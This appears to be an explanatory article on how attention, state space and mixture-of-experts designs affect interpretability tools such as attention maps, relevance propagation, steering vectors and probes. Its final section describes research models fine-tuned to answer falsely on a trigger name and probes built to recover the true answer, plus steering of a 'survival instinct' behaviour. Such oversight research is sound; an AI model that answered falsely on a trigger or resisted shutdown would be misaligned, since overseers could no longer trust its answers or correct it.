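# How the choice between attention, state space models and mixture-of-experts affects the interpretability and control of language models

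## How attention, state space and expert layers compute, and what inspecting them involves

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most models alternate between two kinds of steps. One moves information between tokens, so that the vector that represents "she" can include information about a name earlier in the sentence. The other processes each token's vector separately. Engineers can build each kind of step in more than one way and choose mainly on cost and accuracy, but the choice also matters to anyone who wants to understand or change what a model is doing inside.

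Interpretability research explains a model's outputs in terms of its internal numbers. Control here means changing the model's behaviour by changing those numbers directly, for example by adding a vector, editing a stored fact or switching off a component. It does not include prompting or retraining.

Language models mainly use attention or a recurrent state to pass information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer takes a weighted average of the information stored for all earlier tokens. A layer with a recurrent state instead stores what it retains of the past in a vector or matrix of fixed size, which it updates at each token. State space models (SSMs), of which Mamba is the best-known family, and linear attention both use such a state. Other layers process each token separately. These can be dense feed-forward layers, which use all their parameters for every token, or mixture-of-experts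 (MoE) layers, which contain many small networks and run only a few of them for each token.

The choice between attention and state space layers is separate from the choice between dense and expert feed-forward layers, so a model can combine attention with experts. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, builds on the mix of Mamba and attention layers in two older NVIDIA models and replaces the dense feed-forward layers with experts.

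### The residual stream

In all these designs each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write one round of a transformer as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

The first update comes from attention and the second from the dense or expert layer. In a recurrent layer, the output read from the state replaces the attention update. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

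Because the components' outputs are added together, an inspector can split a logit into the amount each component contributed. For a transformer, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum with one term per attention head, one per feed-forward layer and one for the original token. In practice the split is approximate, because models normalise the vector before the output matrix and normalisation is not linear. The split also counts only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may matter a great deal because a head in layer 10 uses its output, but the sum attributes little of that effect to the layer 3 head.

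The numbers in the stream are not labelled with what they represent. For vectors with 4,096 entries, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. Networks can use these extra directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. One consequence is polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to one. Herbst and colleagues call polysemanticity the main difficulty in interpreting language models. Much of the argument about architecture concerns whether some designs produce less of it.

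### Attention

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. From each token's vector a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Its output at token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. The head compares the current query with every earlier key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights. Another matrix then maps the result back into the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues treat the head as two units that an inspector can study apart: a query–key part, which fixes where the head looks, and an output–value part, which fixes what it copies from there.

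An attention layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens and stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens as separate entries in the key–value cache. An inspector can examine these weights and entries, and can remove or swap one token's entry without changing the others.

Attention weights alone don't show how much each token contributes, because they leave out the length of the value vectors. Suppose a head has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens. The softmax gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first token appears to dominate. But if its value vector has length 0.1 and the second token's has length 5, the first contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second one of length 0.53. Ferrando and colleagues warn of this and describe corrections that weight each link by the norm of the vector it carries. Weights in deeper layers are also harder to interpret because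 the vector at position $j$ already contains information from other tokens. A large weight on position $j$ in layer 20 may reflect information that earlier layers moved there and that has little to do with word $j$.

### A recurrent state

An SSM layer replaces the look back with a running summary:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The matrix $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ what the new token adds to the state, and $C_t$ what the layer outputs from it. In Mamba all three depend on the current token, so the layer can keep information from one token for a long time and discard information from another immediately. The effect of $A_t$ compounds, so a state component multiplied by 0.99 at each step keeps 61% of its size after 50 tokens, while one multiplied by 0.9 keeps about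 0.5%.

In linear attention the state is a matrix. Each token adds the product of its key and value, $k_t v_t^{\mathsf T}$, and later tokens read the matrix with a query. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used form, also fades and partly overwrites the old content before it writes. In the plain version, a query equal to one stored key returns that token's value plus a share of every other value whose key is not orthogonal to it. A 128-dimensional space holds at most 128 mutually orthogonal keys, so some mixing is certain from the 129th token on. In practice it starts much earlier because the keys are not all orthogonal. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) makes the same point in terms of superposition: many updates share one state over a long text, so its features should be expected to overlap.

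In a state space layer, researchers can inspect the state after each token, the update made at each token, and the factors that control forgetting. The layer does not store links between tokens, but researchers can unroll its recurrence into a matrix that resembles attention weights.

### How much each one stores

An attention head whose keys and values have 128 dimensions each adds 256 numbers to its cache for every token. A recurrent head with a state of 128 by 128, the size in the Gated DeltaNet layers that Young studied, holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. The cache reaches that size at 64 tokens and keeps growing. At 32,768 tokens it holds 8,388,608 numbers, 512 times as many as the state.

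The crossing point shifts in production models because many attention heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has two key–value heads of 256 dimensions in each attention layer, according to Qwen's model card, so each of these layers stores 1,024 numbers per token. Each Gated DeltaNet layer has 64 value heads; with one 128 by 128 matrix for each, the layer's state comes to 1,048,576 numbers. An attention layer's cache therefore matches a recurrent layer's state in size at 1,024 tokens and is 256 times as large at the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens.

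A state space layer's state is much smaller than an attention layer's cache, but not necessarily easier to inspect. The cache keeps separate entries for each token, while any number in the state can depend on all the text so far. An inspector who replaces the state with one from another run replaces all of that history at once.

### Dense layers and experts

A dense feed-forward layer multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries after the nonlinear function are the neurons. Ferrando and colleagues explain that people try to read neurons because the nonlinear function makes each one more likely to stand for something. Without that function, one could rotate the middle vector, undo the rotation in the second matrix and get the same output, so no single entry would mean anything in particular.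 Because the function acts on each entry separately, such a rotation would generally change the output.

An MoE layer has $N$ such networks, the experts $E_1$ to $E_N$. A small router scores them for each token and selects $N_A$ of them. The output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i E_i(x)$$

where $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives to expert $i$, and is zero for every expert it did not select. Many models add one or two shared experts, which process every token. Herbst and colleagues define routing sparsity as $N_A/N$, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing. For Mixtral-8x7B, an early open MoE model, it is 0.25.

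Unlike a dense layer, an expert layer gives the inspector a discrete record of which experts ran for each token and with what weight. A selected expert may still write a vector close to zero, so Herbst and colleagues do not take a high router weight as proof that the expert contributed significantly. There can also be many experts to inspect. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 60 expert layers with 512 routed experts each, or 30,720 in total, and the router in any one layer can pick about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets of ten.

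### Designs in current use

Hybrid models, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones, are now used well beyond research labs, and most of the large ones also use experts. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 60 layers in 15 identical blocks. Each block has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, with an expert layer after each of the four. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses the same pattern with 256 experts, according to its model card. The documentation for the *qwen3_5 module* in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, describes a dense variant with the same three-to-one mix and ordinary feed-forward layers in place of expert layers. Variants like these would be good test subjects because they exchange information between tokens in the same way but process each token differently.

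Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines full attention layers with layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet. The model card lists how many layers of each type it has. K3 also uses Attention Residuals, which change how information moves across the model's depth (Kimi, 2026). Its residual stream may therefore not be a simple sum, and inspection tools that assume it is may need to be adapted.

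Gated DeltaNet and its relatives are forms of linear attention. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is an example of an SSM in the narrower sense at this scale, and it combines Mamba layers with attention layers and experts. Models without recurrent layers are still in use. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, Trinity-Large-Thinking, from the US start-up Arcee AI, alternates attention layers that cover a section of the text with layers that cover all of it.

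| Model | Between tokens | On each token | Parameters, total and active | Routed experts per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet and 15 attention layers | Experts | 397B, 17B | 10 of 512 (2.0%) | Qwen |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention and 24 attention layers | Experts, one dense layer | 2.8T, 104B | 16 of 896 (1.8%) | Kimi |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mamba and attention layers | Experts | 550B, 55B | 22 of 512 (4.3%) | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
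| Trinity-Large-Thinking | Attention layers only | Experts | about 400B, 13B | 4 of 256 (1.6%) | The Decoder |

Expert layers are common outside this group too. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, in public preview since 6 October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, citing the model card, reports that the model activates four of 128 experts plus a shared one, and gives a slightly higher active count of about 52 billion.

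Developers use hybrid designs mostly for efficiency. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that its hybrid design reduces attention computation and cache size. On long outputs, it reports 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times that of Kimi-K2.6, but only 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5-397B, which is also a hybrid. NVIDIA ran its model on different serving software from the others, so the architecture does not account for the whole gap.

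The popularity of combined designs makes it hard to tell how each component affects interpretability. If Qwen3.5 is easier or harder to interpret than an older dense transformer, the cause could be the recurrent layers, the experts or the training data. Separating these causes requires a comparison that changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

### The tools, and what a positive result proves

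Researchers use a small set of tools on all these models.

- A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the current word is a verb. If it works on new text, the information is present at that point in a form that a simple classifier can extract.
- Ablation removes or zeroes a component. If the model then fails at a task, it depended on that component for the task, at least on the inputs tested.
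- Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. If the output moves towards the other run's answer, the difference between the two activations causes a difference in the output.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large set. If the features rebuild the activation well and respond to recognisable things, the activation has a short description that a person can read.
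- A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to push behaviour one way. If behaviour shifts as intended, that direction is sufficient to produce the shift.
- A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. If the behaviour survives when the researcher disables everything else, these components are enough for it on the inputs tested.

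Probes can also measure how widely a concept is spread across a layer's neurons. Herbst and colleagues use k-sparse probing, which gives the classifier only the $k$ neurons whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept. Success with a single neuron suggests that the layer has a monosemantic neuron for the concept. If the probe needs dozens, the concept is spread across many neurons.

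A probe can detect a property that the model never uses. Suppose a probe recovers the length of the current sentence from layer 12 with 95% accuracy. The model may use that length to determine when to end the sentence, or the length may be a by-product of tracking position that no later layer uses. To find out which, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by erasing the direction the probe found and checking whether sentences still end where they should. The same doubt applies to SAE features, because a dictionary can describe the activations well even if the model doesn't compute with its entries.

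Interventions can also give misleading results. Ablating a component can have no effect because another component does the same job, or a large effect because zeroing a layer gives later layers an input unlike any in training. A steering vector may work through a mechanism that the model never uses without the intervention.

The residual stream has the same form in most of these architectures, so a probe or steering vector applied there carries over with little change. Tools for inspecting the inside of the layers need adapting. Standard SAE features are vectors, but each token writes a matrix into a Gated DeltaNet state, and Young points out that such features cannot replace that write. In mixture-of-experts models, the router makes a hard selection, so a small patch in an early layer can change which experts run later, and the measured effect then includes that change. An expert also has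 activations only for the tokens routed to it, so any probe on it uses a sample that the router has already filtered.

All six tools act on the model's internals. A separate question is how much a model can compute without writing readable text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the length of the longest chain of computation the model can carry out without writing it down.

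### What one might expect of each design

Before any experiment, people have had reasons to expect more from one design than from another.

Attention helps inspectors because it shows the links between tokens. If a model answers a question about a contract from the wrong clause, an inspector can look for the heads that linked the answer to that clause and intervene on only those links. But the inspector has to correct the attention weights for the size of the value vectors and for mixing between tokens in earlier layers. There can also be too many weights for anyone to read. For a text of 262,144 tokens, a single head that covers the whole text produces about 34 billion.

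People disagree about whether the recurrent state makes a model easier or harder to inspect. One argument is that compression may hide information, because the layer has combined the tokens and there may be no clean way to find out what the state still holds about, say, token 500. The opposite argument is that everything a purely recurrent layer passes on from the past has to go through the state, so an inspector knows where to look, and the state does not grow with the text. This second argument is sound for a model made only of recurrent layers, but it is much weaker for a hybrid, where information can travel through the attention layers instead. Qwen3.5 has one attention layer after every three recurrent ones, so failing to find information in its recurrent states would not show that the model had forgotten it.

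Researchers hope that experts divide the work. An expert that processes only some of the tokens has fewer concepts to store and less need to superpose them. Herbst and colleagues cite earlier work on toy models in which superposition fell as routing became sparser. If each expert also had one job, an inspector could label experts instead of neurons, and could switch off a particular job. Researchers disagree about what the jobs are. Some find that experts specialize in broad subjects such as biology or code, others find that they respond to particular tokens or to syntax, and Herbst and colleagues argue that they perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

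The sceptical view is that experts only add more parts to inspect. The layer's formula doesn't require experts to divide tokens in a way that a person would recognise, and training also shapes the division for reasons unrelated to meaning, because engineers need every expert to handle a share of the tokens. The Decoder reports that in early runs at Arcee AI, some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving until the team changed how it corrected for uneven load. With this kind of correction, the router chooses an expert partly based on the token and partly based on which experts have received too few. Only measurements on trained models can show how far the first factor outweighs the second.

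## Attention maps recovered from Mamba

Attention seems easier to inspect than Mamba because attention weights link each token to earlier ones. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) shows how to calculate similar weights for Mamba from quantities that the layer already uses. This makes Mamba easier to inspect, but how much easier depends on how complete the recovered weights are and on whether attention weights explain a transformer.

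### Unrolling the recurrence

Take one channel of a Mamba layer and suppose that its state is a single number. The update is $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t$, the output is $y_t = c_t h_t$, and the state starts at zero. Substituting each state into the next gives

$$h_1 = b_1x_1, \quad h_2 = a_2b_1x_1 + b_2x_2, \quad h_3 = a_3a_2b_1x_1 + a_3b_2x_2 + b_3x_3$$

Every output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weight of token $j$ in output $i$ is

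$$\alpha_{ij} = c_i \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k \right) b_j \qquad (j \le i)$$

The product is the fraction of token $j$'s contribution that survives until token $i$. With $a_2 = 0.8$, $a_3 = 0.5$, $b = (1, 0.5, 2)$ and $c = (1, -1, 2)$, the layer becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1\\ y_2\\ y_3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ -0.8 & -0.5 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0.5 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_1\\ x_2\\ x_3\end{pmatrix}$$

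For the inputs 1, 2 and 1, the recurrence and the matrix both give $y_3 = 5.8$. The matrix form is exact for this part of the layer, but the matrix changes with the input text, as it does in attention.

Attention weights are never negative and each row adds up to 1, but these entries can be negative and their rows need not add up to 1. In the example, the second row is entirely negative, and the rows add up to 1, −1.3 and 5.3. The link between two tokens also depends on the tokens in between. If $a_3$ drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the first two entries of the third row shrink to a fifth of their size, and so do the entries for those tokens in every later row. In a single attention layer, a token in between can weaken a link only by taking a larger share of the softmax.

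Mamba also produces far more attention matrices than a transformer. A real Mamba channel has a state with $N$ components, each of which produces its own matrix, and the channel's matrix is the sum of these. Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small image model, has 384 channels per layer, while DeiT-Tiny, a comparable transformer, has three heads. Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba models generally have about $100N$ times as many matrices as transformers, a difference of three orders of magnitude. With Mamba's usual state size of 16, Vision-Mamba-Tiny has 2,048 times as many per layer as DeiT-Tiny, or 128 times as many if only the sum for each channel is counted.

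There are too many of these matrices to inspect individually, so Ali and colleagues averaged them over the channels. They then adapted attention rollout, a method for transformers that adds the identity matrix to each layer's map to account for the residual stream, then multiplies the maps of all layers together. Averaging can hide links between tokens when positive and negative entries cancel. If one channel links two tokens with a weight of 0.8 and another with −0.8, the average is zero even though both channels use the link.

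Ali and colleagues tested the maps mainly on image classifiers. In one test, they blacked out the image patches that the map ranked highest and measured how fast accuracy dropped. A lower area under the accuracy curve means a better map. Rollout scored 18.8 on a small Vision Mamba and 20.6 on a vision transformer. When they blacked out the least relevant patches first, where a higher area is better, the transformer scored 43.5 and Vision Mamba 41.9. They warn that such scores are suitable for comparing explanation methods on one model, but don't show that one model is more explainable than another. Vision Mamba may simply lose more accuracy when patches are blacked out, regardless of the map's quality.

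### What the matrix leaves out

Before a Mamba block updates its state, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it. If the convolution spans four tokens, an influence that the recovered attention matrix assigns to token 10 may really come from token 7. An activation function called SiLU follows the convolution. After the state update, the block multiplies the output by a gate computed from the current token and projects the result back into the residual stream.

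Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, multiplied these parts into one larger matrix,

$$H = W\alpha ZM$$

where $M$ is the convolution, $Z$ the activation and $W$ the gate. On a small Vision Mamba, heatmaps from the full matrix matched the outline of the pictured object with 79.6% pixel accuracy, against 72.4% for the state update alone. Leaving out only the convolution cost almost ten points, and leaving out only the activation cost 0.3. This test rewards maps that highlight the object, whether or not the model relied on it. On Mamba language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the full matrix also improved on the earlier one, but by only about 2% in a test that restores the most relevant words first.

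*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the model's output instead. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score for a prediction back through the network layer by layer, so that the input tokens' shares add up to the original score. A simple version multiplies each input by its gradient. In Mamba, the shares from this version fail to add up correctly at the activation, the state update and the gate. For example, if the two factors multiplied at the gate are $2x$ and $3x$, the output is $6x^2$. At $x = 1$ the output is 6, but the input times the gradient is 12, so the input's share is twice the total.

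MambaLRP corrects this by treating half of the gate's output as a constant. In the state update, it holds $a$, $b$ and $c$ constant, which amounts to using the matrix $\alpha$ for that step. It therefore includes the hidden attention map, but also accounts for the rest of the block and carries the result through all layers.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the importance rankings by replacing input features in ranked order, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. They then measured the area between the two resulting curves, which is about zero for a random ranking.

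| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-2.8B | Medical biographies, Mamba-2.8B | ImageNet, Vision Mamba small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Hidden attention, rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
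| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

The hidden attention maps beat all the purely gradient-based methods in these three columns, so they capture something the model uses, but MambaLRP captures considerably more. Its rule for the state update matters most. On the film reviews with Mamba-130M, removing that rule lowered the score from 1.978 to 0.577, while removing the gate rule lowered it only to 1.721. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) report higher scores than MambaLRP's on two sizes of VMamba, another image model, but they did not test language models.

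MambaLRP explains a final prediction, while *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) recovers links between tokens inside each layer, similar to those attention provides. LATIM splits a block's output into one vector per earlier token, including the effects of the convolution, gate and output projection, and then measures the size of each vector. The SiLU activation prevents an exact split because it is nonlinear and acts on the sum of several tokens' contributions. For example, SiLU turns 2 into about 1.76, but two separate inputs of 1 give only about 1.46 in total. LATIM applies SiLU to each token's part separately, so the split is approximate.

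In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the error was sizable, averaging 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third. Pitorro and Treviso also trained a version of the model without this activation, which makes the split exact. At this size, removing the activation barely changed translation quality as measured by COMET (83.3, against 83.4 for the original).

The maps were tested on tasks where it is known in advance which tokens should be linked. Models with 13 million parameters learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so a good map should show a diagonal line linking each copied token to its source. On Mamba-2, LATIM reached an average precision of 0.86 and the hidden attention map 0.49. On Mamba-1, the best LATIM variant reached 0.47, hidden attention 0.36 and MambaLRP 0.22. In German–English translation with a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, the error against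 hand-made word alignments was 0.46 for LATIM and 0.84 for hidden attention, each at its best layer, and 0.50 for MambaLRP, which covers the whole model. When LATIM also combined all layers, its error rose to 0.68.

MambaLRP does better on tests that remove words and measure how the output changes, while LATIM usually does better on tests that compare a layer's map with the expected links. Comparing maps with expected links gives weaker evidence about the model, because a network can translate a word correctly without linking it to its counterpart in the layer being tested. Pitorro and Treviso call the copying test a faithfulness test, but it measures how well the map agrees with a plausible solution.

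### Whether attention weights explain a transformer

All this work treats transformer attention as the standard to imitate, though researchers have argued since 2019 about whether it should be. Jain and Wallace found in text classifiers that quite different attention weights could lead to nearly the same prediction. For example, if two tokens have the same value vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.1 and 0.9. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their position as treating attention as one plausible hypothesis.

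*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined the question on bounded Dyck languages, a task with a known algorithm. These languages consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, with a limit on how deep they nest. After "([]" the only correct closing bracket is ")". A programmer would keep a stack of open brackets, and the corresponding attention pattern would point from each position to the last bracket still open.

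The proof covers two-layer transformers and assumes that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, and that the model predicts optimally at every length. Under some further technical conditions, the two halves of a matched pair must cancel out, so that inserting "[]" earlier in the text doesn't change the prediction. This balance condition requires the difference between an opening bracket's attention score and its partner's to be the same for every later closing bracket that attends to them. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that gives every token the same weight. In that case the attention layer averages its inputs, the matched pairs cancel, and the feed-forward network after it identifies which bracket is still open. The model then solves the task perfectly, but its attention map doesn't show which brackets match.

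Trained models also used many different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head on sequences of fewer than 28 tokens, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All reached at least 97% accuracy on similar sequences. Across 40 random starts, two models' attention patterns on a test string differed by an average squared distance of 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, close to the 2.85 for purely random patterns. Fixing the first layer to the minimal form of the proof reduced the figure to 0.24, so a tightly constrained design can make training settle on similar patterns. The ordinary models also did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 tokens, which suggests that they had not learned the general algorithm. These results show that researchers cannot read the algorithm off a single attention map, though Wen and colleagues say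 that studying the whole network might still reveal it.

Later work on larger models is consistent with this. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention that language models pay to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, results for OPT-1.3B were mixed, and LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse. The LLaMA tests used only two random seeds each, and the researchers confirmed the increase only over short distances. They also raised attention equally in all heads and layers, so the experiment shows that changing average attention is a poor way to improve predictions, but changing a particular head could still work.

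Attention maps can also miss changes. *STAR* (2026) describes an intervention on the hidden states of a robot control model that barely changed the maps in the layers examined. One would expect this if the intervention had less effect on where attention moves information from than on the information itself. A large attention weight also doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites older experiments in which heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important when researchers removed them.

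The best recent evidence in favour of attention comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They agree that averaging attention weights over heads is unreliable. They removed parts of the context, observed how the model's output changed, and used the results to learn how much each head's weights should count. The resulting scores matched those of methods that need many removals for every explanation, with much less computation. Attention weights therefore contain information about which parts of the context affect the output, but interventions were needed to learn which heads to rely on.

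### How much of the advantage remains

Attention maps are still easier to use in transformers than in Mamba. A transformer provides one map per head, with weights that are easy to compare. For Mamba, researchers have to calculate the maps, choose how to combine thousands of channels, and account for the convolution and the gate. They can cut individual links between tokens in both designs, using attention knockout in transformers and an adapted version in Mamba.

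In both transformers and Mamba, an attention map shows which tokens may have influenced the output, and someone has to check these candidates by intervening. MambaLRP's rankings do well in such checks on Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These studies therefore give little support to the claim that one can see what a transformer is doing but not what Mamba is doing. None of them used the same intervention test to compare a transformer and a Mamba language model of equal size and training, so the remaining difference has not been reliably measured.

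The conclusion also applies more to Mamba than to the hybrids now in wide use. Wolf and colleagues extended the matrix view to three other recurrent designs, Mamba-2, RWKV and Griffin. Pitorro and Treviso expect LATIM to work on DeltaNet, a relative of the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5, but did not test this. They also caution that models mixing attention with state space layers may need a different decomposition.

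## Steering, probing and editing facts in Mamba and RWKV

In April 2024, two groups tested whether tools that read and change a transformer's activations also work on recurrent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, steered and probed Mamba and RWKV, a family of recurrent models that uses a form of linear attention. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for where Mamba recalls facts and tried to edit those facts. Most of the tools worked on the models tested, which had up to 7 billion parameters. However, many of these tools act on the residual stream, which transformers and recurrent models both have.

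### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds a steering vector from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows a certain behaviour and the other with the opposite answer. One question, for example, asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researcher records the residual stream at the answer letter and averages the difference over all pairs:

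$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{opposite}]$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual questions. The researcher then adds a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ while the model answers new questions. A positive multiple should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one should weaken it.

Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same text, after fine-tuning both on the same chat data. They tested steering on seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy, refusal and a "survival instinct". Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (hallucination). It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. These figures come from the best layer for each multiplier, so choosing the layer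 in advance should not be expected to produce larger effects.

The comparison at the larger size was between RWKV-v5 7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering had smaller effects on RWKV for some behaviours, but the effects were more regular, whereas Llama's response did not always grow with the steering multiplier. The two models were trained differently, so the contrast may have little to do with recurrence.

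Paulo and colleagues show that CAA works on recurrent models without modification. Their results don't support their expectation that these models would be easier to steer because their state compresses the past. CAA has since proved less dependable on language models in general. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites work in which steering success varied substantially with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. A behaviour that barely responds to steering in Mamba may therefore be hard to steer in a transformer too.

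### Steering the state

Paulo and colleagues also introduced state steering, which computes the same average difference from the recurrent state and adds it to that state. This shifted behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering one alone, but less than the sum of the two separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding the state vector slightly reduced the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the effects overlap because changing the residual stream already changes the state. They plot this comparison without giving exact values.

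For state steering, Paulo and colleagues added the state vector only once, just before the response, whereas CAA adds its vector at every token to influence a longer text. The recurrence carries the change forward, but the change fades as older information in the state decays. Its effect on the text can last longer, because the words the model writes under its influence become input for later words.

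One demonstration took the difference between the states after "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to RWKV-v5's state before the model wrote a story about dogs. The story came out in French. Another vector, for the style of a text message, produced a short cheerful message at strength 1 and only "U ok?" at strength 2. These are individual examples without success rates, so they show that the method can work but not how often.

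### The tuned lens

The logit lens is a simple way to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at that layer. This often works badly in early layers, where the vectors are not yet in the form that the output matrix expects. The tuned lens first corrects them with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, which researchers train separately for each layer:

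$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The training objective is to match the model's final prediction.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for RWKV-v4 3B, and compared them with lenses for Pythia, a family of transformers. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

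Mamba's lenses made worse predictions than the others at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect this is because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. Early in the network, the vector still resembles the input token, so the lens tends to return that token instead of a prediction. If they are right, the difference comes from a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

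### Probes on models trained to answer falsely

Another experiment tested whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B on each of eleven tasks. They trained these "quirky" models to give true answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematically false ones when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones.

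They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false examples, scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69. All six methods with published results scored higher on Mamba, by 0.01 to 0.07. The paper's main table shows a much larger gap for one of them, but the 0.52 it lists for BTLM seems to be an error, since the results for the individual tasks average 0.71.

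The averages combine tasks with very different scores. On Mamba, probes reached 0.97 or 0.98 for sentiment but only about 0.5 for modular addition and squaring. The model's own answers to hard modular addition questions scored just 0.59 even with Alice in the prompt, so there was little knowledge for the probes to find. Its answers on squaring scored 0.77, so there the probes missed something the model could do. BTLM's results on these two tasks were similar.

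Paulo and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that combines the probe outputs from all layers and flags examples unlike the easy Alice ones. It performed slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.76 to 0.82 depending on the probe, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

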